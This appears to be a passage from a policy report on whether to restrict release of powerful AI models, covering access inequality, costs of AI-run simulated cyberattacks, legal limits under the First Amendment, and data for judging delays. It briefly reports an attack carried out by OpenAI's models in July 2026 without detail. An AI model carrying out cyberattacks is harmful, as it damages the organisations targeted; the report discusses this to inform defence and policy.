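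Unequal access is a more visible harm of restricting release. Trump and colleagues observe that Glasswing relied on partners with large security teams and close ties to Anthropic. Organisations outside such a programme have to use the models available to them. During the attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that systems like the one that stopped this attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated. He says a hospital cannot change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

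Price also affects access. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these models, and low prices also help attackers, but a small organisation that wants to test its own network may be able to afford only an open model.

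Running an access system requires money and skilled staff. Even Anthropic, one of the richest AI companies, could not check Mythos's findings as fast as the model produced them. A university custodian would instead check applicants and their results, but it would also need experts, for as long as the model remained useful. Jamie Yassif's warning that academics can't afford such systems applies even if the custodian only decides who gets access.

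Restricting a model can be expensive and may still fail. Jim Brase doubts that tiers of access can work once anyone else has a copy. His doubt applies most to plans that let approved scientists download the model. It applies much less when scientists use the model on the custodian's computers and never receive the weights, although a thief could still steal them. A developer that wants to restrict a model should therefore pay for hosting if it can, instead of relying on users' promises.

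### Free speech and mandatory limits

A developer, journal or private funder in the United States can decline to share a model for almost any reason. The government has less freedom to block a release, because the First Amendment protects publishing as well as speaking. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", which means stopping someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War.

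A grave enough danger might justify an exception. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case months later, after others had published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. The case also showed that a restriction achieves little once someone else has the same knowledge.

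Computer code is harder to classify because it expresses ideas and also does things. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before posting the source code of an encryption program. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules in the meantime. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not the ideas it expressed.

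Those judges were considering code that people write and read. Few people could learn an idea by reading a model's weights, so the government could argue that weights are more like a machine than an essay. A developer could reply that researchers study weights and share them as part of reporting their work. The paper and the training code have a stronger claim to protection, and a law that exempted them would do little to restrict a small university model.

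Bloomfield and colleagues propose letting a federal agency limit who may use a biological model. A court would probably ask whether the danger was serious and specific, and whether a milder measure would have worked. Grant conditions are legally safer for the government because a scientist can turn the money down, but they can't control what someone says outside the funded project. Requiring tests of a model restricts speech less than banning its publication, though courts may still reject disclosure rules. In 2024 an appeals court ruled against part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle content such as hate speech.

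These limits partly explain why so many American measures are voluntary. Other countries balance free expression against safety differently, so a restriction that an American court would strike down might be lawful in Europe.

### Data that would help to settle the question

To find out whether delays work, researchers mainly need to know, for each dangerous ability, when the developer discovered it, when defenders got access, when a repair was ready, when most users had the repair, when an open model first matched the ability, and when the first attack occurred. Anthropic and its partners must have much of this information for Glasswing. With those dates, someone could do the calculation in the infusion-pump example with real numbers and see which step took the longest.

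Biology needs its own measurement of how quickly others catch up with a restricted tool. The observatory that RAND is building to rate biological tools could record when an open tool first does as well as a restricted one. The tests should use unpublished data, since public tests seem to make open language models look closer to the leading models than they are.

To measure the harm that restriction causes, custodians could record how many people apply for access, how long they wait, who is refused, and which countries and kinds of institution the applicants come from. A custodian that can't accept every qualified applicant could choose among them by lottery. Comparing what the lottery's winners and losers produced over the next few years would give a much better estimate of the lost research than asking the losers what they might have done.

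The attacks prevented by delaying a model's release are the hardest effect to measure. Once open models matched the restricted model, researchers could compare how often attackers used flaws that defenders had fixed during the delay with how often they used similar unfixed flaws. By November 2026, VulnCheck had linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and it knew of attackers using only two of them. This may be because defenders fixed the others in time or because attackers had no interest in them.
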